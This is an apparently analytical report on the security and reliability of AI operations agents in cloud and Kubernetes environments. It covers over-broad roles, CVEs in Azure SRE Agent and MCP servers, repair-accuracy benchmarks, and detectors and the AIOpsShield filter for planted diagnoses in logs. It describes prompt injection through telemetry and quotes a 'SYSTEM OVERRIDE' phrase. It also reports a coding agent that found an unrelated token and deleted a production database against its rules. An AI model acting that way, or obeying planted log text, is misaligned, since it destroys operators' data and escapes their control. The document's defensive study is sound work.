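Ready-made roles also tend to grant broad permissions. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the broad policy that AWS supplies for its agent's changes, allows every operation on all services except nine that it names. It therefore covers AWS's store for passwords, and it will cover services that AWS has yet to launch. The per-operation credentials keep the AWS agent from using the whole policy at once, but another program with the same policy would not be restricted in this way. For customers who write their own roles for the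 agent's investigations, AWS recommends read-only permissions, limited to particular resources where possible.

An agent that spans several environments adds to the problem. Azure SRE Agent can now connect to many AWS accounts, but the customer sets the AWS tools and approval rules once for all of them. If a team relaxes a rule for its test account, the rule is also relaxed in production, and only the role in each account can give the agent different permissions in test and production. Some other AI software on Kubernetes is far more exposed. CraftedSignal (2026) describes installations of Mage AI, a data pipeline tool, that anyone on the internet could open without logging in and whose service account had full control of the cluster by default.

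### The same agent with a wide and a narrow role

Suppose the lamp shop's company runs 40 services on one Kubernetes cluster, in eight namespaces of five services each. Every service has its own service account and three secrets: a database password, an encryption key, and a key for an outside company's service. The numbers are invented, but the permission rules are Kubernetes' own.

A cluster-wide write role lets the agent create and change workloads in every namespace and read all secrets. A role for checkout alone lets it read checkout's logs and edit checkout's deployment, which specifies the version to run and the number of copies, but does not grant permission to read secrets. The table also shows how much the narrow role exposes if checkout moves to its own namespace.

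| What the agent can do | Cluster-wide write role | Checkout role, shared namespace | Checkout role, own namespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services it can change directly | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Secrets it can read directly | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrets it can pass to software it starts | 120 | 15 | 3 |
| Services whose accounts that software can use | 40 | 5 | 1 |

The third row holds even though the checkout role can't read any secrets, because a deployment specifies which secrets Kubernetes hands to the program and which service account the program runs under. According to the Kubernetes documentation, permission to create workloads in a namespace therefore gives access to its secrets and to the rights of every service account in it. Editing an existing deployment has the same effect, because Kubernetes starts new copies from the edited description. The documentation recommends treating boundaries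 inside a namespace as weak. Giving checkout its own namespace cuts the reachable secrets from 15 to three, and the agent can still make all the same repairs to checkout.

An attacker could get from checkout to other services even if the agent has the narrowest role. They plant a diagnosis that recommends a replacement version of checkout from a source they control, and the agent installs it. The attacker's program now runs as checkout and holds its three secrets. With the database password, it can read and alter orders. If shipping, invoicing, refunds and stock control all use the same orders, the attacker can feed false data to four more services whose deployments the agent has no permission to edit. The payment company's key probably works from outside the cluster, so the attacker can keep using it after the engineers remove the false version, until they replace the key. Kubernetes roles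 don't limit any of this, because they don't control what a stolen password gives access to elsewhere.

With the cluster-wide role, the attacker can name any of the 40 services in the false diagnosis, and would do best to choose one with a powerful service account. A privileged workload can also take over the machine it runs on, along with everything else running there. An account that can issue tokens for other service accounts would let the attacker keep access after the original hole is closed. Once the attacker's program is installed, it can send requests to the cluster without the agent, so the attack can continue even if the agent then becomes suspicious.

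Some permissions that look read-only are also dangerous. An agent that can list secrets can read their contents. An agent that can read from a machine's Kubernetes service through a proxy can run commands in every container on that machine, and those commands bypass both the audit log and the checks on new workloads. An administrator might easily grant this second permission to an agent meant only to diagnose problems.

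A workable compromise is to give the agent broad read access, except to secrets, and limited write access. Microsoft suggests read access across a subscription and specific write roles for single resource groups. dbandaru suggests separate agents, with separate identities, for different groups of users. Sub-agents inside one Azure SRE Agent would not provide this separation because they share an identity.

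### The open message hub in Azure SRE Agent

In early 2026, a flaw let outsiders eavesdrop on other companies' Azure SRE Agents. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, found the flaw (CVE-2026-32173). Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) describes it based on Tsarimi's post.

The agent streamed all its activity through a message hub over a persistent connection. To connect, a client had to present a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, which gives each organisation its own section, called a tenant. Microsoft had registered the hub's application as multi-tenant, so any account in any organisation could get a valid token for it. The hub checked that the token was genuine and issued for this service, but not whether the caller belonged to the organisation that owned the agent or had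 any role on that agent. It then sent every event to every connected client.

An eavesdropper needed the agent's web address, which Enclave called predictable, and about 15 lines of code. They could then read users' prompts, the agent's answers and reasoning, and every command with its full arguments and output. When Enclave gave its own test agent a routine task, the intercepted stream included deployment credentials for live web applications. Such credentials normally allow publishing new code, so an eavesdropper could have used them to change the applications.

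Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial company SIX Group, told Network World that the leak did not automatically compromise a customer's infrastructure. But it could be more useful to intruders than many flaws that only expose data, because they usually have to work hard to understand an unfamiliar system, and the agent may already have done that work. Hagenah compared it to watching "a privileged operator think out loud".

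MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official catalogue record, gives the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The score reflects that an attacker without any privileges could cause a serious loss of confidentiality but could not directly change or disrupt anything. Microsoft labels the flaw "Critical", although CVSS classes 8.6 as high. At least one listing gives 7.5, on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component. The record classes the problem as improper authentication, which means failing to establish who is calling. By Tsarimi's description, however, the hub identified the caller but did not check what that caller was allowed to see.

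Microsoft repaired the hub on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the vulnerability record on April 2. The record's catalogue number dates from March 10, the day the agent left preview, but companies can reserve numbers in advance, so the date doesn't prove when Microsoft learned of the flaw. Enclave advised everyone who had used the preview to assume exposure and review any credentials that had passed through the agent. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. This is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, because an eavesdropper left no trace that a customer could find.

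### Secrets in the transcript

The stream revealed so much because an agent's transcript, the running record of its messages, contains much more than its final report. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the software around a model adds each command's output to a list of messages and passes the list back to the model for the next step. A password printed at step three is still in the list at step 30, and anyone who can read the full transcript can find it, even if it isn't in the final report.

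Customers' own staff may be able to read it too. On Azure, the Reader level of access includes the agent's conversations, and Microsoft recommends that level for auditors, compliance teams and other interested colleagues. Most of them would never get the deployment credentials for a live application, but they could come across those credentials in a conversation like the one in Enclave's test. AWS's agent keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action, and it can't alter existing entries. This helps investigators after an attack, but the agent also can't remove a secret it has recorded by mistake. AWS doesn't filter personal data out of the agent's summaries, and asks customers to remove it before it reaches their logs.

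Telling the agent never to print passwords is a weak defence. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model enforces such written rules, and that text it reads later can override them. Azure SRE Agent refuses to run Key Vault commands, which is a firmer defence, but other commands can also print credentials. It is more effective to replace credentials often, so that a leaked one soon stops working, and to check permissions for each conversation. Hagenah wants such services to verify that the token is valid and that the caller may see the particular stream, conversation or command output they ask for.

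### A second Azure flaw, in August

Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830, on August 6, 2026. Few details are public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) describes missing authorization that allows "an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network". The CVSS score is 9.9. The score's components, listed in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), indicate that an attacker needs a low-privilege account but no help from any user. The attack can cause serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and can affect more than the flawed component. An official fix exists, and no working exploit was known when Microsoft set the score.

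The August flaw was therefore harder to reach than the hub, which required no privileges, but potentially much more harmful, since it could let an attacker change and disrupt systems, not only read from them. The record doesn't include which check was missing, who found the flaw, or whether a "low-privileged" attacker needed an account with the victim's organisation, so linking the flaw to the gaps between Azure's user levels would be a guess.

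### Flaws in other vendors' agents and tools

No comparable flaw exposing one customer to another appears to be public for AWS's or Google's operations agents. This is only mild evidence that they separate customers better, because many security researchers may not have looked yet. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a flaw in a related product, a plugin for the company's AI security reviewer. The plugin failed to check who owned a storage location, so a remote attacker might have obtained a customer's source archive, including any credentials in it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) lists a flaw in Azure's MCP server, which dbandaru's guide connects to Azure SRE Agent. Attackers could use the flaw to make the server send requests on their behalf and so gain privileges.

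The largest group of disclosures concerns open-source MCP servers that let agents control Kubernetes. Several of the flaws bypass the settings that customers rely on to keep an agent read-only. One popular server, mcp-server-kubernetes, has options that restrict the agent to harmless tools. Before version 3.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), it applied them when it listed the available tools but not when a client called one, so a client that knew the name of a hidden tool could still use it. A similarly named project, mcp-kubernetes-server, checked only the first word of a command to decide whether it would change anything, so a harmful command could follow a harmless one on the same line, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) describes another flaw in that project that let an outsider without a login run commands on the host machine,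 even in read-only mode.

These are ordinary software flaws, which a developer can find by testing, fix, and test again. A more capable or more suspicious model would not have helped, because an attacker could send requests straight to the flawed server. A planted diagnosis exploits the agent's judgement, which platform patches do not address. Model training and independent review of changes do address that problem.

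Some attacks work only if the assistant acts on planted text and the server fails to check the resulting request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes one against mcp-server-kubernetes. An attacker with limited access, such as a developer who can deploy programs but doesn't administer the cluster, runs a program that writes a specially prepared line to its log. When an administrator later asks an AI assistant to read the logs through the server, the line leads the assistant to call a tool with an extra option. The vulnerable server passes the option on unchecked, which sends the administrator's cluster token to the attacker.

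A check on options is easy to get wrong, though. In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026) reported a way around the same server's check for dangerous options, which could again give an attacker the token. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.8 and was fixed in version 3.9.0. Cal OES's *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*, a warning from California's emergency services office, adds that an attacker could move on to other clusters that share credentials.

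An attacker who steals the token can do more than one who deceives the agent. Deceiving the agent means persuading it to take each harmful step, and some products refuse certain operations outright. With the token, the attacker can bypass the agent and do everything its roles permit until the token expires or someone revokes it. Only the limits enforced by the cluster still apply, and in the lamp shop's case they determine whether the attacker can read three secrets or 120.

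## Damage without an attacker

An agent with the lamp shop's cluster-wide role can break the shop by mistake as easily as on an attacker's behalf. These mistakes also matter for security because, if ordinary traffic can lead an agent into a bad repair, an attacker can cause damage without planting any text. The risk depends on how often agents get repairs wrong and whether outsiders can cause those errors.

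### Correct diagnoses and failed repairs

The SREGym benchmark by Clark and colleagues tests diagnosis and repair together. The agent has 30 minutes to work on a live Kubernetes application that contains a fault. It submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the application works again. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

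Each agent attempted the 90 problems three times in a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a restarting service or a slow network. Stratus is a research agent built for operations, while Claude Code and Codex are coding agents. Each cell gives the quiet result, then the noisy one.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and working repair | Repair failed after a correct diagnosis | Repair worked after a wrong diagnosis |
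|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 60.7% / 53.7% | 16% / 14% | 54% / 60% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 54.8% / 39.6% | 11% / 23% | 62% / 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 53.3% / 45.9% | 24% / 23% | 35% / 39% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 27.4% / 26.7% | 32% / 30% | 22% / 25% |

Even after a correct diagnosis, between a tenth and a third of repairs failed. Agents also repaired many faults they had misdiagnosed, either by applying a standard fix for the symptom or by trying again when the problem persisted. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Retrying raises the benchmark score, but in production each extra attempt changes a live system on the basis of a wrong diagnosis.

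A repair can fail without causing damage. In one problem, the shop's front end lacked a setting it needed. Stratus raised the memory limit of a different service, which did not fix the fault but probably did little harm. SREGym's failure rates do not measure damage, because it does not count how often a repair made things worse.

A second benchmark tests whether the chosen repair suits the fault. For *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) caused 302 incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google. The incidents covered six services and eight kinds of fault, such as a crashed service, a memory shortage, or a failure of DNS, the system that turns service names into network addresses. Each method received the logs, metrics and other records and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault, a repair and the target of that repair.

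The five strongest language models, all of which used retrieval, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the service and the fault type correctly, its repair was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. Of the invalid repairs, 1.3% had the wrong target and 67.9% had the wrong operation, such as restarting a service whose DNS was broken. That restart interrupts customers and doesn't fix the DNS.

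These failure rates overstate how often a repair would do harm. All five models scored zero on the two DNS categories, which make up 96 of the 302 incidents. Qi and colleagues attribute the zero scores in the live tests partly to plans that didn't specify which dependency to repair. An engineer could supply the missing dependency, and software might reject the plan. Without the DNS incidents, the models' rates of valid repair would range from about 54% to 88%.

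The live tests do not show whether the benchmark rejected repairs that would have worked. Qi and colleagues ran one model's plans on a real cluster, and all 146 plans they labelled valid restored the service. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was already labelled valid, so a successful "invalid" plan could not appear in the results. They also created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disrupts systems on demand. Clark and colleagues object that such tools produce symptoms without a defect, so the only real fix is to switch off the tool.

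The two benchmarks' results also differ partly because SREGym's agents could watch the system and try again, while the models tested by Qi and colleagues chose only once. An operations agent that acts immediately on its first plan is more like the models that chose once. In both benchmarks, a reviewer who checked only that the diagnosis was right would still approve many repairs that do not work.

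### How agents reach a wrong diagnosis

Agents that misdiagnose a fault often stop at the first thing that looks abnormal. Clark and colleagues found this in every agent they tested and call it a greedy approach. In the problem with the missing setting, neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. In another problem, where a database had an invalid password, one agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed a low memory limit. Faults below the application were even harder to diagnose. When a disk returned read errors, the agents blamed the application and did not suggest checking the disk in any of nine runs.

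In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning in more detail. They ran ten combinations of agent and model on the same 500 incidents in a train-booking application. The agents named the right service in 42.6% to 90.0% of incidents, depending on the combination. General research and coding agents, which could keep querying the data as they learned more, beat the agents designed for root cause analysis. A research agent called ThinkDepth.ai got the best result, 90.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reached 79.2% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus.

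The researchers then read all 154 failed investigations by that agent, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, and sorted the errors. One investigation could contain several errors.

| Error in the failed investigations | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what a signal meant, such as which of two services had caused an error | 86% | 62% |
| Never tested the supposed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
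| Blamed the service with the loudest symptoms | 42% | 33% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |

Failed investigations took more rounds of queries than successful ones, at 38 against 31 for Sonnet. A long investigation is therefore not a sign of care and might even be a warning. Even when the agents diagnosed an incident correctly, their explanations were incomplete, and no combination scored above 0.67 out of 1 for tracing how the fault had spread from service to service.

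Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to design extra checks, which require the agent to survey the data first and to reconcile its diagnosis with the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. In one repeated test it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, so the agent still misdiagnosed almost half the incidents. The checks reduced most kinds of error, but agents misread signals about as often as before.

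### Provoking a mistake

An attacker can exploit several of these mistakes. They can flood a service with malformed requests so that it produces a surge of errors, and an agent that blames the service with the most errors may then try to repair it even though it is healthy. The agent may also fixate on the surge because it appears early, while the real problem, perhaps an intrusion elsewhere, leaves less obvious evidence.

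Traffic alone misdirected an agent in an experiment by Pasquini and colleagues. When they tested ordinary injection prompts, the agent often ignored the injected text and instead diagnosed the errors that their tool's requests had caused.

SREGym also includes metastable failures, in which a temporary shock overloads a system and the system stays overloaded after the shock has passed. In one example, services in the hotel-booking application gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. Under 3,000 requests per second and a brief shortage of processing power, the retries kept the system overloaded. An attacker could send such a load, and the overload could continue after the attack stopped. No agent identified both causes in any of the metastable problems, although some restored service by correcting a setting and restarting the affected services.

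An attacker who provokes an error has much less control than one who plants a diagnosis, because they can't make the agent install their software and may not be able to predict which repair it will choose. The likelier results are an unnecessary restart, a rollback that removes a working feature, or a large bill for extra capacity. But cleaning the text in logs would not help, since the errors and the load are real.

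Nobody seems to have measured how reliably outsiders can do this. SREGym's noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it was random and included many disturbances that an outsider couldn't cause, such as restarts of unrelated services. An attacker who chose disturbances to fit a target might do better, or might find the agent's responses too erratic to exploit.

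### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The database was hosted by the cloud company Railway. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. In Shah's LogJack, the same model issued dangerous commands in 18% of harmless cases.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X the next day. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one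 request, and Railway deleted the production volume in nine seconds, according to Crane, without asking for confirmation.

Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent used an account-wide token it had found on the user's machine, and that deletions through the API were immediate and irreversible. Deletions through Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour grace period. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had previously explained this difference to another customer, whose volume was lost on April 13.

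The accounts differ on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway said that the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and that the company also keeps separate disaster backups off site.

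Railway did recover the data, though Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion that the company still could not say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. On Sunday Crane reported that the data was back. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Railway could therefore have ended the disruption much sooner if the request had reached the right person.

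Railway then extended the 48-hour grace period to the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the change prevents a runaway script or an overeager agent from wiping data in one request. It would also protect the data if an attacker had deceived the agent, as long as someone notices the deletion within two days. It does not stop anyone with such a token from reading the data.

Crane emphasized a "confession" that the agent wrote after the deletion, in answer to Crane's question. In it, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes a security executive who treats the statement as revealing, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour that does not describe what led to it. The statement is better evidence that the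 agent's instructions contained a rule against destructive commands, and that the rule did not prevent the deletion.

The case also shows a gap in the advice on least privilege. Nobody had given the agent the token, so a review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed the danger. An agent with a command line can use any credential it finds, and so can an attacker who controls the agent.

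Cursor is a coding tool, but a user of Railway's built-in assistant describes a similar loss during a diagnosis. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user, johanstivenrengifo, says they asked the assistant to analyse a connection error and it deleted the database along with its disk, then set up an empty one. Nobody has confirmed this, and Abdelwahab writes that the assistant holds all destructive operations for the user's review. Both accounts could be true if the user approved a change without understanding it.

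### Disputed outages at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage at AWS. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the agent make changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a system that customers use to examine their costs. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. They also described an earlier outage that involved Amazon Q Developer.

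Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It blamed user error, a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that the region was in mainland China and the event was brief.

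Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Both the sources and Amazon describe an AI tool operating under a role with excessive permissions, but they disagree about whether the tool's choice or the role was to blame. Amazon has not published its internal review, and there is not enough public information to establish what Kiro did or whether an engineer with the same role would have done the same.

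Amazon publicly called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". But it had told the newspaper that user error was to blame "in both instances", and that the earlier one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Something apparently happened, but outsiders can't tell how serious it was.

In another case, from March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document and reported that Amazon had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before a meeting about the outages (cited in Fortune, 2026). Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

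By Amazon's own account, an AI tool passed bad advice from an outdated page to a person, who acted on it. An attacker would want the same effect from a poisoned runbook. In this one case, human review failed to stop an AI tool's mistake.

### Why these cases give no rate

Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often agents damage production, because no company involved has published how many changes its agents made without trouble. The public cases are also unusual. Crane had reason to publicise the deletion, and employees spoke to a newspaper about Amazon. A company that quietly restores a backup has no reason to announce it, so the true number of incidents is probably higher than the public one, by an unknown factor.

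An error rate for agents would also mean little without one for people, who sometimes delete databases by mistake too. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. A fair comparison would have to use similar tasks, since engineers may give agents the easy changes, and consider the severity of mistakes as well as their number.

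## Filtering telemetry before the agent reads it

A planted diagnosis comes from outside the agent, so an operator can try to stop it before the model reads it. The operator can run a detector over everything the agent receives and block whatever looks like an attack, or remove all text that an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks hostile. Detectors are easier to adopt because they require no changes to the agent or its model and the large cloud providers offer them, but most have caught almost nothing in tests on logs.

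### Why detectors miss injections in logs

A detector is usually a small classifier trained on examples of prompt injections and harmless text. It gives each piece of text a score, and the surrounding software blocks anything above a threshold.

Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors alongside the agents in their AIOpsDoom attacks: Prompt Shields, a commercial service on Microsoft's Azure; Prompt-Guard2, an open model from Meta; and DataSentinel, a language model trained against simulated attackers who adapt to it. Each detector checked every line that reached the agent, including shell command output. In LogJack, Shah scanned the 32 attacks with several products, which recorded their verdicts without blocking anything.

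| Detector | Test | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| Prompt-Guard2 (Meta) | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| DataSentinel | AIOpsDoom | 15% |
| Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Model Armor (Google) | LogJack | 0 of 32 |
| DeBERTa classifier (ProtectAI, open source) | LogJack | 1 of 32 |

The one LogJack attack that Microsoft's product caught contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Shah also tried the guardrails in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, but they do not inspect tool results, so they never checked the logs. When Shah reported the gap in Model Armor, Google replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme.

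All the guardrails recognised the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting, although the paper gives no counts. Shah calls the effect "contextual camouflage". Timestamps, severity levels, service names and stack traces surround the planted text, so a classifier trained on blunt commands scores the whole record as ordinary.

In the extended version of their paper, Pasquini and colleagues agree that detectors train mostly on free-flowing language, which telemetry does not resemble. But they put more weight on the meaning of the injected text, because a planted diagnosis does not try to replace the agent's task.

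If the formatting is the cause, an operator could extract each user-supplied field from its log line and give the detector only that field. This would not help if the meaning is the cause, because "downgrade the database to fix the compatibility problem" looks like harmless advice in any format.

Tests outside IT operations suggest that filters miss more hidden instructions when the wording is harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) hid instructions in documents and scored them with Prompt-Guard2. The larger version missed 22% of the instructions with harmful wording and 69% of those with harmless wording. The smaller version missed 90% and 97%. Both versions gave the attacks they missed scores that indicated near certainty that the text was safe.

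*Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026) found the same confidence in a detector built on a Llama model. The detector missed 122 attacks that borrowed the vocabulary of a profession, and it rated 118 of them clean with high confidence. An operator therefore cannot rely on sending uncertain cases to a person, because most of the missed attacks will not be among them. General safety filters are no substitute. *PARSE* (2026) describes a test in which Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, flagged none of these camouflaged attacks and only 11.1% of the blunt ones. The filter looks for content such as threats, which a recommendation to change a server setting does not contain.

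Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested released detectors on the kind of text that agents' tools return. At their default settings, the detectors caught many injections but also flagged a fifth of harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. If software dropped every flagged output, an agent making ten queries would have about an 89% chance of losing at least one harmless result (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the errors are independent). With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, almost every injection got through.

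PIGuard had caught nearly every attack at the same 1% false-alarm rate on BIPIA, a collection of injections in material such as emails and tables. A detector's published score is thus poor evidence of how it will perform on a log store, and buyers should ask for a test on their own telemetry.

### Asking a language model to judge each record

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the detector. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues placed NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, between a security agent and its model. Before the agent's model reads a message, a separate call to a language model checks whether the message contains an attack. The prompt for this check distinguishes logs that describe an attack, such as a failed login, from logs that contain instructions to the reader.

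The test set contained 200 attacks hidden in text made to look like web requests, system logs and login banners, along with 1,000 real log lines as harmless examples. A 14-billion-parameter model with a plain classification prompt caught 25.0% of the attacks. With the guardrails, the same model caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless line.

This is by far the best result for a detector on text formatted like logs, and it shows that this formatting alone doesn't necessarily hide an attack. But the attacks came from jailbreak collections, which are mostly requests for plainly harmful content, and none was a plausible false explanation of an outage. The guardrails did worst, at 80%, on one collection in which the model classified ten requests as ambiguous. A well-written false diagnosis planted in telemetry would probably look even more ambiguous.

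Checking is also slow. A harmless message took a median of 14.1 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the plain prompt, because it passed through three model calls in a row. Generating the main model's answer and checking it took much of that time, so a filter that only checked the input would be faster. When the researchers used a smaller model to decide which messages needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58.0% of the attacks.

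A detector can make an attack harder, but attackers can keep rewording their text until it gets through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, therefore treats input classifiers as a useful precaution that offers no guarantee.

### How AIOpsShield works

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield that finds in advance where outsiders' text can appear in an application's telemetry, then hides whatever is in those places from the agent. It does not try to judge whether the text is hostile.

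The setup happens before the agent goes into service:

1. The crawler from the AIOpsDoom attack tool lists the application's entry points. Engineers can add any that it missed, since they know the code.
2. The same tool's fuzzer sends its usual requests, with a unique marker word such as CANARY in place of an attacker's text.
3. The software collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitalisation or in base64, a common text encoding.
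4. It derives a template for each kind of record that contains the marker. For strict formats such as JSON, a program can do this directly. For looser log lines, a language model writes a regular expression, which is a pattern that separates the fixed words from the parts that vary, and gives each varying part a name.
5. It labels the parts that held the marker as untrusted.

A pattern that matches the word CANARY might not match a real attacker's sentence. The software therefore replaces the marker with random strings of many kinds of characters, shows the model five such versions of the record, and requires one pattern that matches all five. It tests each pattern the model writes and returns an error message until one works. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the patterns, because they are not guaranteed to be right for every possible input.

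While the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between it and the systems it queries:

1. It intercepts each response, whether from a telemetry tool or a shell command.
2. It compares the response with the templates.
3. Where a record matches, it replaces each untrusted part with a label and a number. The same text always gets the same label, even in a later investigation.
4. It puts the record back together and passes it to the agent. The original stays in the log store, where engineers can read it.

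### One failed login through the filter

SocialNet, the test social network, records an error when someone tries to log in under a name that does not exist. During setup, the fuzzer sends the marker as the user name and in the Referer header. In simplified form, the log then contains this line:

```
[error] login.lua:51: login failure: User: CANARY is not registered, client: 203.0.113.7, referrer: "CANARY"
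```

The language model turns it into a template with three named parts:

```
[error] login.lua:51: login failure: User: {username} is not registered, client: {address}, referrer: "{referrer_url}"
```

The marker appeared in the user name and the referrer, so those fields are untrusted. It did not appear in the client address, which the server records itself.

Months later, an attacker puts a false diagnosis in both of the untrusted fields. The agent receives this:

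```
[error] login.lua:51: login failure: User: User#12 is not registered, client: 203.0.113.7, referrer: "Referrer_url#16"
```

The agent can still tell that a login failed, why, and from which address. Because the labels are consistent, it can also count failures per label. Five hundred failures for User#12 suggest one person or program retrying, while 500 failures with different labels suggest someone guessing names. The false diagnosis never reaches the model, so its persuasiveness doesn't matter.

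### The test against AIOpsDoom

The automatic setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. HotelReservation's low count is consistent with outsiders being able to write only to its traces. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their main attacks with the filter in place, and none succeeded, compared with 90% without it.

The result shows that the templates work on the records they cover. It is much weaker evidence that they cover everything, because the setup and the attack use the same crawler and fuzzer. The setup tool has very likely already found any field that the attack tool can reach. A stronger test would have used a different team or tool to look for fields that the setup missed.

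The researchers also tested whether hiding user text makes the agent worse at its job. They ran a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks from the AIOpsLab benchmark, with no attacker, three times per task in each condition. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it. The researchers concluded that the difference was statistically insignificant.

That is correct, but the test had little chance of detecting a loss. Five of the 12 tasks failed in every run, with or without the filter, so the filter could not have lowered their success rate. Four others succeeded in every run under both conditions, which suggests that they were easy. With 36 runs per condition, the filter would have had to roughly halve the number of successes for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

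The choice of tasks is a bigger problem than their number. All 12 come from two faults, a service listening on the wrong network port and an unregistered database account. Neither fault involves user input, so the test contains no case in which user text might have helped. AIOpsLab's tasks also run only on SocialNet or HotelReservation, not on AstronomyShop, the application for which the filter has the most templates.

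### Log formats that change

AIOpsShield depends on three assumptions about telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues assume that an application can produce only a fixed set of records, which a defender can list before deployment. This is reasonable for one version of a program, because developers wrote every logging statement and the defender has the code.

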